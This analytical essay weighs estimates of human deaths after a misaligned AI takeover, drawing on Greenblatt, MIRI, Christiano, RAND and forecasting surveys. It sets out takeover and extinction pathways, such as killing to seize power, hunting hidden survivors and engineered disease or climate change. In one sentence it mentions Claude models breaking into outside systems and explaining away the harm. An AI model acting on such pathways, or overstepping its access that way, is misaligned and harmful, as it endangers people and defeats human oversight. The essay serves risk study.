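If misaligned AI systems took over and nobody, rich or poor, could correct them or switch them off, it would still be uncertain how many people would survive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extinction needs a separate explanation from mass harm. People live all over the planet in very different conditions, so anyone who predicts extinction has to show why resistance, adaptation and simple survival would all fail.

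Estimates of the death toll range from nearly everyone to almost no one. They come from a handful of researchers who argue mostly on blogs and forums, and nobody has the data to settle the question. Their reasoning is more useful than their numbers. Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI would care about people even slightly.

### What people would die of

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, describes three causes of death in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. An AI might kill people to take power or keep it. Its industries might make the planet uninhabitable. Or it might want to kill people, or to change them so much that they would consider the change as bad as death.

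A weak AI has the most reason to kill for power, because it can't be confident of winning while people are able to resist. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, and the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely at least one would gain from mass death. But killing could backfire, because an AI may need human allies for a while and needs human workers until machines can run without people. Greenblatt finds it somewhat reassuring that coups usually kill only a small share of a country's population. Coups are weak evidence, though, because their leaders want people to rule over and an AI might not.

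Industrial growth could ruin the habitat through waste heat alone. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled ten times, and the energy came from fuel or reactors instead of sunlight already reaching the ground, the extra heat would equal about a sixth of what Earth absorbs from the Sun. That would warm the planet by roughly 10 degrees Celsius before any knock-on effects. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that level in a decade, and an AI that didn't care about people would have no reason to stop then.

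Greenblatt considers hostile motives the least likely of the three. They could arise because training data contains so much about people that an AI might develop strong preferences about what people should be like. He thinks an AI that reflected on its aims would probably settle on less specific ones.

### The case that nobody survives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect a misaligned AI to kill everyone. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. That figure allows for the possibility that AI never takes over, so their estimate of the chance of extinction if it does must be at least as high.

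In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives the basic argument by considering a superintelligence that is completely indifferent to people. He quotes Yudkowsky that people are "made of atoms which it can use for something else". The same is true of the air, water and food they depend on. The AI could take both Earth and the rest of the solar system, so it wouldn't have to choose between them. It could also kill people without touching them by enclosing the Sun to collect all its energy, which would make Earth freeze. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that when AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people "tend to die as a side effect".

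He also thinks people would remain a threat, because a species that has built one superintelligence might build another with different aims. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching everyone forever. A commenter on his post replied that an AI society would have enough resources to assign several superintelligent guards to each person. This reply is convincing if the AI has already secured its power, since the guards would use only a small share of its resources, but less convincing if the AI is only slightly stronger than its opponents.

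MIRI adds that machines copying themselves exponentially could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months. If that took ten doublings, as in the waste-heat example, the machines would have to double about every ten days. Davidson and Hadshar expect today's physical technology to allow roughly yearly doublings, so MIRI's timing relies on something like molecular machines, which are much more speculative. Slower growth wouldn't save anyone from an AI that stayed indifferent to people, but Earth would remain habitable for years.

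Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them around. He accepts that an AI that felt the same about people wouldn't kill them. His argument therefore depends on the claim that an AI wouldn't care about people in this way, which most of his critics dispute.

### What it would cost to spare people

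Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that Soares should say how much an AI would gain by killing everyone. He guesses the gain would be between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. The main drawback of keeping Earth habitable would be a delay in the AI's expansion, probably closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt reaches similar figures.

The loss is so small because nearly everything a superintelligence could ever use lies in other galaxies. The expansion of the universe is carrying those galaxies out of reach, but this takes billions of years, so a delay of one year loses roughly one part in billions.

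For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People collectively spend far more than that on protecting nature and on many other things that most of them hardly care about. Christiano concludes that even a tiny preference about people would matter more to the AI than the extra resources. A tiny preference for getting rid of people would likewise outweigh the resources needed to do it.

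Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, agrees that an AI would give up little by sparing Earth, but denies that this is a reason to expect it to. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. He compares asking an AI that had enclosed the Sun to leave a gap for Earth to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford but wouldn't pay unless he wanted to.

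How much sunlight the AI would have to give up depends on what it is trying to preserve. A gap in the enclosure would have to follow Earth around its orbit. Leaving a permanent ring open instead would lose about 4 parts in 100,000 of the Sun's light, equivalent to about $7 million of Arnault's fortune. But keeping people alive doesn't require lighting the whole planet. By Yudkowsky's figures, human bodies use about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, which is about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. Growing their food would take many times more, but the total would still be a tiny share.

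Yudkowsky and Christiano both think that an AI completely indifferent to humans wouldn't give up resources to spare them, but that an AI that cared about them slightly, and in the right way, would. They disagree about which kind of AI people are likely to face.

An AI could lose much more by sparing people if it had to compete with other AIs. Suppose two equally strong AIs double their industries every month, and one pauses for a month to protect people. It ends up half the size of its rival, so its share of their combined resources falls from a half to a third. This is why Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect a long struggle, because he thinks a single AI would quickly gain a decisive lead. If he is right, the winner would lose very little by sparing people.

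### Whether people could be worth keeping

An AI that gives no weight to human welfare might still spare people who were useful to it. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) applies economists' models of bandits and dictators to such an AI. If several of these AIs competed for what people produce, and people could move between them, each AI would limit its theft to avoid driving people away. An AI with no rivals would take some of what people made but leave them enough to keep working, as a far-sighted autocrat would.

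Thompson's bleakest case is an AI with no long-term stake in humanity. Even then, the AI couldn't steal goods that didn't exist yet. People could choose to produce only what they needed to live on, and the AI would have to pay in advance if it wanted more. The very worst outcome would happen only if people had no way to punish the AI and nowhere to flee, and the AI was short-sighted.

This assumes that people produce something the AI can't get more cheaply without them. Yudkowsky and MIRI make this objection to a related argument from comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, trade lets the more productive country get the same hot dogs and buns for 25 hours of work instead of 26, and the other for 45 hours instead of 50. But the principle assumes that both countries continue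 to exist. After the car arrived, horses could still pull carts, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of their hay.

Thompson gives a good reason to expect people to survive while machines still depend on them, but a poor reason to expect this after full automation. By then, machines could probably produce more than people could with the same land and sunlight.

### Greenblatt's estimate

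Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25 percent and expects about half of all living people to die. He describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, but gives most of the numbers behind his conclusion.

Industrial growth accounts for the largest share. He gives an 85 percent chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cared or because someone else would reward it. He first assumes that such a motive would fail about 20 percent of the time, which leaves roughly a 70 percent chance that it exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). After adjusting for AIs that care a great deal and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he arrives at a 25 percent chance that industrial growth kills a large share of people, which includes a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

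He adds a 4 percent chance of extinction from hostile motives and 5 percent from the takeover itself, for a total of 24 percent, which he rounds to 25. The 5 percent applies only if industrial growth hasn't already killed everyone. Treating the three as independent risks gives about 22 percent, but the difference is too small to matter for guesses this rough.

In the remaining 75 percent of cases, he expects 35 percent of people to die. He doesn't explain that figure, but it is supported by his other numbers, which imply that industrial growth short of extinction would kill about 16 percent of people on average, and a takeover that left survivors about 21 percent. Combining these with a few percent for hostile motives gives about 36 percent. Expected deaths across all cases come to about 51 percent of people, with 25 points from extinction and about 26 from the other cases (35 percent of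 75).

A coin toss between everyone dying and no one dying would give an average of one half, so that average doesn't mean that half of humanity would probably die. Greenblatt does take the outcomes in between seriously. He gives a 10 percent chance that industrial growth kills a large share of people but not everyone, and he thinks the takeover itself could kill most people or almost none. But if 35 percent of people died, the more than five billion survivors would be far too many to call a small society.

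His definitions also affect the count. He considers people alive if they agreed to have their minds moved onto computers, so the chance that no biological humans remain could be higher than 25 percent. But he counts living people as dead if an AI has turned them into very different people against their will. He also counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years.

Commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt first gave a 50 percent chance that the AI would kill more than 99 percent of people. He later lowered this to perhaps 20 percent. That is less than the 25 percent his notes give for killing everyone, so differences of a few percentage points in these estimates are not meaningful.

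### How much depends on slight care

Greenblatt's result depends mostly on his 85 percent chance that the AI has some motive to keep people alive. He thinks an AI with all the power and no such motive would end up killing everyone, and his 15 percent chance of extinction from industrial growth equals his 15 percent chance that the AI has no such motive. The table shows how the result changes with the 85 percent figure if his risks from hostile motives and the takeover stay the same. It assumes that even a slight motive always prevents industrial growth from killing everyone.

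| Chance of a slight motive to keep people alive | Chance of extinction after a takeover |
|---|---|
| 85% | 22% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 15% | 86% |
| 10% | 91% |

The bottom row is close to MIRI's figure. One reader of Greenblatt's notes shared many of his intuitions but put the chance that the AI would care slightly about humans at no more than 10 to 15 percent. People can accept nearly all of his reasoning and still expect extinction if they think this chance is low, and nobody knows how to measure it.

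Part of the 85 percent comes from kindness and a somewhat larger part from trade. Greenblatt thinks it slightly more likely than not that the AI would be kind enough by itself to keep people alive. It might also do so because it expected to meet aliens who would offer something for them. He counts acausal trade too, in which parties that can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return.

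Trade seems a weak reason to expect a living human population. Soares thinks an AI could plausibly sell humans to aliens, but he expects it to sell stored copies of their brains after their bodies had died. An AI might prefer this because, by Greenblatt's figures, keeping people only as digital minds might take a trillionth of its resources, while preserving Earth might take close to a billionth. Without trade, Greenblatt's estimate of the chance that an AI would care slightly about humans would be near 50 percent, and extinction would be about as likely as not.

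Christiano has a better argument that a misaligned AI might be kind to humans. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and they give some weight to the wishes of weaker creatures, even when they gain nothing by it. AI systems also learn from human writing, and developers reward them for treating people well. One species is a very small sample, but the human example makes it hard to be confident that such kindness is extremely rare.

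MIRI replies that training tends to produce crude substitutes for what the trainers wanted. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar and fat because that taste once led them to nutritious food, but now it leads them to junk food. An AI's care for people might similarly turn out to be care for something it could later produce more efficiently without them. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that only a few of the ways an AI could care about people would turn out well for them, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might keep people but edit them to suit its tastes, much as a conservationist might remove the most painful parasites from nature. Or it might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever.

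Only some of these examples support a prediction of extinction. In others, people survive but live badly or under rules they can't change. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore make a stronger case that the future would be bad than that everyone would die.

The kind of care also matters, because even a billionth of the reachable universe could contain a galaxy. An AI that simply chose between Earth and another galaxy might take the galaxy, but one that gave a small share of its resources to each of its aims could keep Earth. Greenblatt means the second kind and finds it fairly natural, since even people who try to do as much good as possible probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy.

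An AI that did care about people could still fail to protect them if it was impatient, had to compete with other AIs or never got around to such a minor priority. People and organisations rarely act on small wishes unrelated to their main work, even when doing so would take few resources. An AI might also explain away evidence that it was doing harm, as the Claude models that broke into outside systems did. Caring slightly about people would do little to stop an AI from killing them during the takeover itself, when sparing them might make the AI lose.

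A takeover would also be evidence that developers had failed to make the AI care about people, because an AI that cared might not have seized power. But an AI could be kind to people without accepting their authority, as people are kind to their pets. So 85 percent looks too high, especially because much of it depends on trade, but 10 percent looks too low for systems trained on human writing.

### Why half of humanity is a narrow target

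In a reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin argues that an AI would probably kill either very few people or nearly all of them. People who saw their habitat being destroyed would fight back, and they would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies can keep deaths low for a long time, but deaths rise steeply once these fail. Levin also thinks that an AI able to kill half of humanity would soon be able to kill everyone many times over.

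He compares this to airliner accidents, the vast majority of which kill no one. He says about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill around a third or half of the passengers.

The comparison works best if everything depends on one decision by one AI. Otherwise it is doubtful, because passengers are all in the same crash, while people live in many thousands of different places. An AI might also stop killing once further killing brought it no benefit. Greenblatt asks whether killing 90 percent of people instead of 30 percent would improve the AI's chances of taking over. If it wouldn't, an AI that killed only to win might stop at 30 percent.

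Levin gives a 29 percent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions, an 8 percent chance that superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. He puts expected deaths after a takeover at around 89 percent of the population. That figure makes sense if only the first two outcomes, which total 37 percent, count as takeovers. If practically everyone dies in the first and half of all people die on average in the second, expected deaths are (29 + 4) / 37, or about 89 percent.

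This makes his figure hard to compare with Greenblatt's 50 percent. Greenblatt defines a takeover in a way that doesn't require anyone to die, so he includes cases in which an AI seizes all power with almost no bloodshed. Levin's calculation appears to leave those cases out. If 29 of his 63 percentage points were nearly bloodless takeovers, expected deaths would be 33 / 66, or 50 percent, the same as Greenblatt's. So the two may disagree much less about the average than it seems.

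They disagree about partial losses, but Levin doesn't rule those out either. He gives them 8 percentage points, more than a fifth of the cases with large losses. He also groups a tiny remnant with extinction, which is reasonable for judging how bad the outcome would be. But a remnant is a reduced population, so we can't tell from his figures how likely extinction is by itself.

### When some people would survive

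A much smaller population is an unlikely result if the AI is completely indifferent to people and expands quickly, because it would have no reason to stop before everyone was dead. It is also unlikely if the AI is overwhelmingly powerful and cares slightly about each person. Such an AI could take over with little killing and then spare everyone while giving up almost nothing, and the population could grow afterwards.

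A misaligned AI is more likely to kill many people, but not everyone, if it can win only by mass killing and then has some reason to spare the survivors. It might care about them slightly, or need human workers until robots could replace them. A war between AIs could also kill a large share of humanity before the winner was in a position to protect anyone.

The size of the surviving population also depends on what the AI values. Greenblatt thinks an AI that cared only slightly about people might destroy the environment and keep them in shelters. If it respected each person's wish to live, it would have to build room for about eight billion. But if it valued only the existence of humanity, a few thousand people might be enough. They would form a small society without work, much as in the original claim, except that they would own nothing and have no say in their future.

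They would also survive only as long as the AI continued to spare them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats extinction after a takeover as a continuing hazard instead of a single event. If the hazard is a constant m per year, the chance that humanity survives for t years is e^(−mt). A hazard of 0.1 percent a year gives a 26 percent chance of extinction within 300 years, about the same as Greenblatt's estimate, and an expected survival time of 1,000 years. If the hazard fell fast enough that the chance of surviving to year t shrank only as 1/t, extinction would still be certain eventually, but the expected survival time would be infinite. The hazard could also rise, because an AI's slight care for people, like any of its other aims, could get lost when it builds its successors.

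## Whether everyone could be killed, or only most people

An AI with a reason to kill everyone would still need a way to reach everyone. A disaster that killed 99 percent of today's population would leave about 80 million people alive, and one that killed 99.99 percent would leave about 800,000. The survivors would mostly be people the disaster had trouble reaching, such as islanders, people in remote regions and people in shelters, so whatever killed the others would probably work less well on them.

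Many accounts of extinction by AI don't explain how everyone would die. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes a rogue AI that might develop weapons for bad actors, cripple infrastructure with a cyberattack or centralise power in a way that brings down civilisation. Civilisation could fall and still leave hundreds of millions of people alive, farming and fishing. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, finds that extinction from any cause would require events that have been very unlikely in the past or have never happened. Past disasters are therefore a poor guide to its probability.

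### RAND's study of three disasters

A 2025 RAND study led by Michael Vermeer examined whether AI could physically kill everyone. Vermeer describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they counted only complete extinction.

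One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one would prove much less, because three people might miss a scenario that exists.

Nuclear war turned out to be the least plausible way to kill everyone. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads between them. People are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to reach everyone, even if an AI launched every warhead, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. The fires would also put less ash into the air than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. Vermeer expects that such a war would be cataclysmic, but that some people would survive and could rebuild the population.

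The RAND team could not rule out extinction through disease. It thought engineered diseases could in principle kill nearly everyone they reached, but communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening. An AI would then have to find and kill those communities some other way while its power stations and data centres were losing their workers. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the study concluded that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down.

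Deliberate climate change came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide alone would probably leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles. Some other greenhouse gases are far more powerful and stay in the air for centuries. Releasing a smaller mass of them than the plastic people make each year could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. RAND called this "a true extinction threat", but found it unclear what AI would contribute. Whoever tried it would have to run a huge industrial project and hide its purpose and effects from the rest of the world.

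Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: extinction as an objective, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and the ability to keep going without people. Today's AI lacks at least the last of these.

Control of physical systems could come sooner. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND raises the possibility that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. Robots that can move around and do varied work don't yet exist in such numbers, but a company or government that built them for ordinary purposes would also be building much of what such an AI would need.

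RAND mostly assessed each disaster separately, but it acknowledges that a capable enemy might combine them, in which case no single method would have to kill everyone. This makes its finding about nuclear war less reassuring, because weapons that can't cause extinction alone could still kill many of the people another disaster had missed.

### How few people could recover

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If 99.99 percent of people died, 800,000 would survive, well over a hundred times that number. A population of 5,000 growing 1 percent a year would return to eight billion in about 1,400 years.

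That calculation assumes the survivors can find each other. Five thousand people in one fertile valley would have much better prospects than a hundred groups of fifty on separate islands with no boats. The smaller groups would face inbreeding, and a single bad harvest or epidemic could wipe out any of them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a population with too few births to sustain itself is not yet extinct, though it may become so. They also note that survivors don't need to restore modern civilisation to keep the species alive.

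A small population would remain in danger for a long time. RAND warns that survivors would be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so extinction could follow even if enough people survived the first one. If the 5,000 survivors grew in number by 1 percent a year, they would need about 230 years to reach 50,000. If they also faced a 0.1 percent chance each year of something that would kill them all, the chance of dying out before then would be about one in five.

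### Who would intend the killing

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort possible disasters by whether anyone meant to kill and, if so, who did. They give one invented story for each of their five categories.

| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | Who dies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines outcompete people for farmland, and food runs out | Most of the people still alive by then |
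| States | Automated defences answer each incident with a larger attack | Almost everyone |
| Institutions | Robotics companies go to war with governments | Most people |
| Individuals | A small group uses AI to plan the killing of everyone | Most people or everyone |
| AI systems | AI wins a war with human allies, then stops needing them | Everyone |

The taxonomy defines "omnicide" as the death of all or almost all humans, so it doesn't separate extinction from a disaster with survivors. Only its last story clearly leaves nobody alive. In that story, the AI systems keep the surviving humans comfortable while building a robot economy that can run by itself. They then use all living things, including people, as fuel and building material.

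A war usually stops when one side wins or neither can fight on, and nobody has much reason to hunt down survivors in remote fishing villages. An AI that still needs the land and materials after the war has a reason to keep killing. Critch and Tsimerman wrote their stories to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone, so the stories are evidence that such events are conceivable but not that they are likely.

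They also define intent more broadly than RAND does, counting a disaster as intentional if someone meant to kill part of the population and the killing spread. In RAND's three scenarios, extinction is plausible only if someone intends it. By RAND's standard, the disasters in the stories about states and companies would probably leave survivors.

Waste heat from a fast-growing automated economy could cause extinction without anyone intending it. This is a more serious challenge to RAND's finding that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident. The finding seems right for an economy of roughly today's size, but it becomes less reassuring as machines get better at building more machines.

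Sienicki and Sienicki identify barriers that would all have to fail for disaster to happen. In their main example, developers fail to align an AI, tests miss the danger, containment and governance are too weak, and people intervene too late or ineffectively. Whatever protects the survivors then has to fail too. If each of these six barriers failed half the time, independently of the others, all six would fail in 1.6 percent of cases.

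But that calculation would be misleading, because the sequence is only an illustration. Someone who used an obedient AI to kill would bypass the alignment barrier, and barriers that depend on the same institutions or infrastructure could fail together. Still, every path to extinction requires every group of survivors, wherever they are, to die out.

### If the AI outlasts the disaster

In 2025, the Existential Risk Observatory published a reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, objecting that RAND gave no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods people had already thought of. The reply offered no counterexample, and a commenter answered that it should have.

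Its better argument is that an AI might gain control after killing very few people, and could then bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan". People who seize power rarely do so by killing all their opponents. For example, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam.

The same commenter objected that losing control to an AI would not make nuclear weapons any more capable of killing everyone, and that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question. This is a fair defence of the study, which asked whether certain disasters could kill everyone in a world that people still ran. But the reply is about what a permanent ruler could do, which the study doesn't settle.

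Hidden groups of people that could survive a single disaster might not survive a continuing search. Suppose the survivors live in 10,000 separate groups. A disaster that destroyed 99 percent of them would leave 100 groups, which could then recover. But if an AI instead kept searching and found 10 percent of the remaining groups each year, it would probably find nearly all of them within about 90 years. At 1 percent a year, this would take more than 900 years, and the groups might grow and divide faster than the AI could find them. A superintelligence with sensors and robots all over the planet would presumably search much faster than that.

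An AI that made the Earth's surface permanently uninhabitable wouldn't need to search for survivors. A shelter can protect people during a temporary emergency, but in this case the people inside would have to produce their own food, air and spare parts indefinitely. A few thousand people might be enough to rebuild a population on a habitable Earth, but they would struggle to maintain the machinery of a sealed habitat for generations.

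A self-sufficient AI that had taken over would already have most of what Vermeer says it would need to kill everyone. It would control the physical systems, it could operate without people, and it would no longer have to deceive anyone. It would lack only the objective of killing everyone, and it might not need that if its industries were making Earth uninhabitable. Living in remote places would then offer people little protection. Their survival would depend mainly on whether the AI cared enough to spare them, which is why estimates that assume a takeover depend so heavily on its motives. RAND's findings are more useful for the period before machines can run without people.

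### What forecasters expect

Few surveys have separate questions about disasters that kill many people and disasters that kill everyone. An early one that did was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 and reported on in July 2023. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about short-term politics and economics.

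*The Extinction Tournament* defines a "catastrophe" as an event that kills more than 10 percent of people within five years. Perhaps nothing in recorded history qualifies, since the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about 20 percent of the world's people but took decades. The paper defines "extinction" as a population below 5,000, so the term could include cases in which the survivors might recover.

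These are the median answers for disasters caused by AI:

| Group and period | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1 in 100 |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | About 1 in 6 |
| AI experts, by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 1 in 4 |

The last column is roughly the chance that an AI catastrophe goes on to kill almost everyone, assuming that extinction always comes through a catastrophe of this kind. The figures are only a rough guide, because a slow extinction might never kill 10 percent of people in any five years, and dividing one median by another is crude. The experts thought a catastrophe nearly six times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the two groups were much closer on how often one would end in extinction.

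The superforecasters' ratio of extinction to catastrophe rose steeply between their 2030 and 2100 forecasts. This would make sense if they expected later AI to be better able to survive the disaster and pursue the remaining people. Their answers about nuclear weapons support this reading. They gave nuclear weapons a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice the chance they gave AI, but thought AI roughly ten times as likely to cause extinction. That implies only about one nuclear catastrophe in a hundred would end in extinction, which fits RAND's conclusion about nuclear war.

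Forecasters who doubted that AI would cause extinction pointed to the logistical difficulty of killing everyone. They also argued that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would gain little from the effort of killing them. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would hunt down every survivor, but a weaker reason to doubt extinction if an AI made the whole planet uninhabitable.

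The ratio and the total risk can move in opposite directions. As Sienicki and Sienicki note about a similar measure, better defences might mostly prevent the disasters that people would have survived anyway. The remaining disasters would then be more likely to end in extinction, even though the total risk had fallen.

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up in April and May 2023, which brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group gave a 20 percent chance of "existential catastrophe" by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 percent. The term included a collapse with no recovery as well as extinction. The groups also estimated the chance that more than 60 percent of humans would die within some five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32 percent and the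 sceptics' was 1 percent.

The concerned group therefore thought existential catastrophe was about five-eighths as likely as mass death, while the sceptics thought it was only about an eighth as likely. The concerned group's estimate was 32 times the sceptics' for mass death and about 170 times theirs for existential catastrophe. Most of their disagreement was about whether a huge disaster would happen, but they also disagreed about whether humanity would recover from one.

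There are two reasons not to rely on the exact figures. The tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its participants had seen little of what AI would soon do. Small changes in wording can also greatly change estimates of rare events. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million when the organisers asked the question differently.

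The participants' track record doesn't show whom to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on those questions, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But all 38 were short-term questions, and skill at predicting the price of solar power may not carry over to predicting human extinction.

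Surveys of AI researchers usually group human extinction with other extremely bad outcomes. In a large 2023 survey, cited in the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, researchers gave a median chance of about 5 percent to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. AI Impacts warns in its *FAQ* on that survey that answers are sensitive to seemingly unimportant wording choices.

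Extinction comes up much less when researchers describe their concerns in their own words. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analysed thousands of such answers and found that most worries were more immediate and social. Someone can think extinction possible and still worry more about problems that already exist, so this finding is consistent with the 5 percent figure.

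In the newest expert survey, conducted in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts give a far lower chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity, and their estimates depend on how fast AI improves before 2030.

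| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of the risk of global catastrophe this century to AI. Some participants expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity.

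The published results include no estimate for extinction, so they don't show whether the share of AI catastrophes expected to end in extinction has changed since 2022. If it is still one in four, as the earlier experts' answers imply, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 would mean a 2.5 percent chance of extinction. The share might be higher in the rapid scenario, because an AI that could match the best humans at physical work would be much closer to surviving without people.

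## Whether the owners of the machines would reduce the population

If developers succeeded in making AI obey a few owners, everyone else would depend on what those owners wanted. Rulers have always needed other people to grow food, fight wars and pay taxes, and this has given ordinary people some protection. If machines could do all of this, the owners would no longer need other people. Some writers conclude that the owners would then kill most people or let them die, and live on in a small society without work.

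The owners of the machines would stop needing people, but it is less clear why they would want to get rid of them, since that would take effort and carry risks.

### From Leontief to Carvalho

In a 1982 passage quoted in *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), the economist Wassily Leontief wrote that human labour had always been the principal factor of production but might not remain so. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that people's role in production would shrink as that of farm horses had before tractors replaced them. He meant that people would matter less to production, not that the population would fall.

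In his magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quotes a passage about a world where a tiny elite controls machines that do everything better than people. Everyone else has become "a useless burden on the system". A ruthless elite might exterminate them, while a humane one might use propaganda or biological methods to lower the birth rate until they died out. A soft-hearted elite might look after them but manage their lives so closely that they became like domestic animals.

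The passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy considered his actions criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. Its main weakness is that Kaczynski never explains why an elite with almost unlimited machine labour would consider other people a burden and want to remove them.

Peter Frase's *Four Futures*, an essay from the time of the 2011 Occupy Wall Street protests, gives a reason. He assumes that machines have replaced human labour and asks whether resources are plentiful and whether society is equal.

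| | Plentiful resources | Scarce resources |
|---|---|---|
| Equal society | Communism: everyone has what they want | Socialism: people share and ration what there is |
| Unequal society | Rentism: owners charge fees for using their designs | Exterminism: the rich kill the poor |

In exterminism, one of Frase's four futures, the rich fear that a large and impoverished population will seize what they have. They can buy people off with welfare, but Frase expects this to encourage further demands. They can retreat behind walls and guards, but the people outside might one day break through. Killing the poor would remove the threat permanently. Frase presents all four futures as simplified types, not forecasts.

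In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) treats mass impoverishment and possible extermination as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. A feudal lord treated his peasants violently and unequally, but he needed them to grow his food and run his estate. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and converts it to make robots, which grow the family's food and build its houses. The family no longer has to trade with anyone, so there are no sales or wages to tax, and it gradually loses touch with people outside. In the extreme case, he writes, AI and robots would serve a tiny elite in palaces after everyone else had been eliminated.

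He gives no probability for this. His account of how the elite would become indifferent is convincing, but people don't usually kill others just because they don't need them. To go from indifference to killing, the elite would need a motive such as fear, greed or hatred.

These arguments concern what future owners might do, unlike conspiracy theories about depopulation, which claim that a secret group is already killing or sterilising people, often through vaccines. None of the writers discussed here claims that such a plan exists, and their reasoning counts against one, because today's rich still depend on workers, soldiers and customers. The world's population is also still growing by roughly 70 million a year. We can test an argument about incentives by looking at how rulers behave when they need people less, whereas a believer in a secret plan can dismiss any contrary evidence as part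 of the plan.

### What happened to the horses

Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, recorded a fall of about 87 percent in the number of horses and mules, from almost 26 million in 1920 to under 3.4 million in 1958. The decline got faster as tractors improved. Numbers fell 44 percent in the twenty years to 1940, 46 percent in the next ten years, and 57 percent in the eight years after that.

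Slaughter explains only part of the decline. Between 1948 and 1958, inspected plants killed about 2.7 million horses and mules for animal food, equal to roughly 40 percent of the fall in their numbers. In 1940 the share was only 6 percent. Few horses live beyond 30 years, so farmers could have caused most of the decline since 1920 by not breeding replacements.

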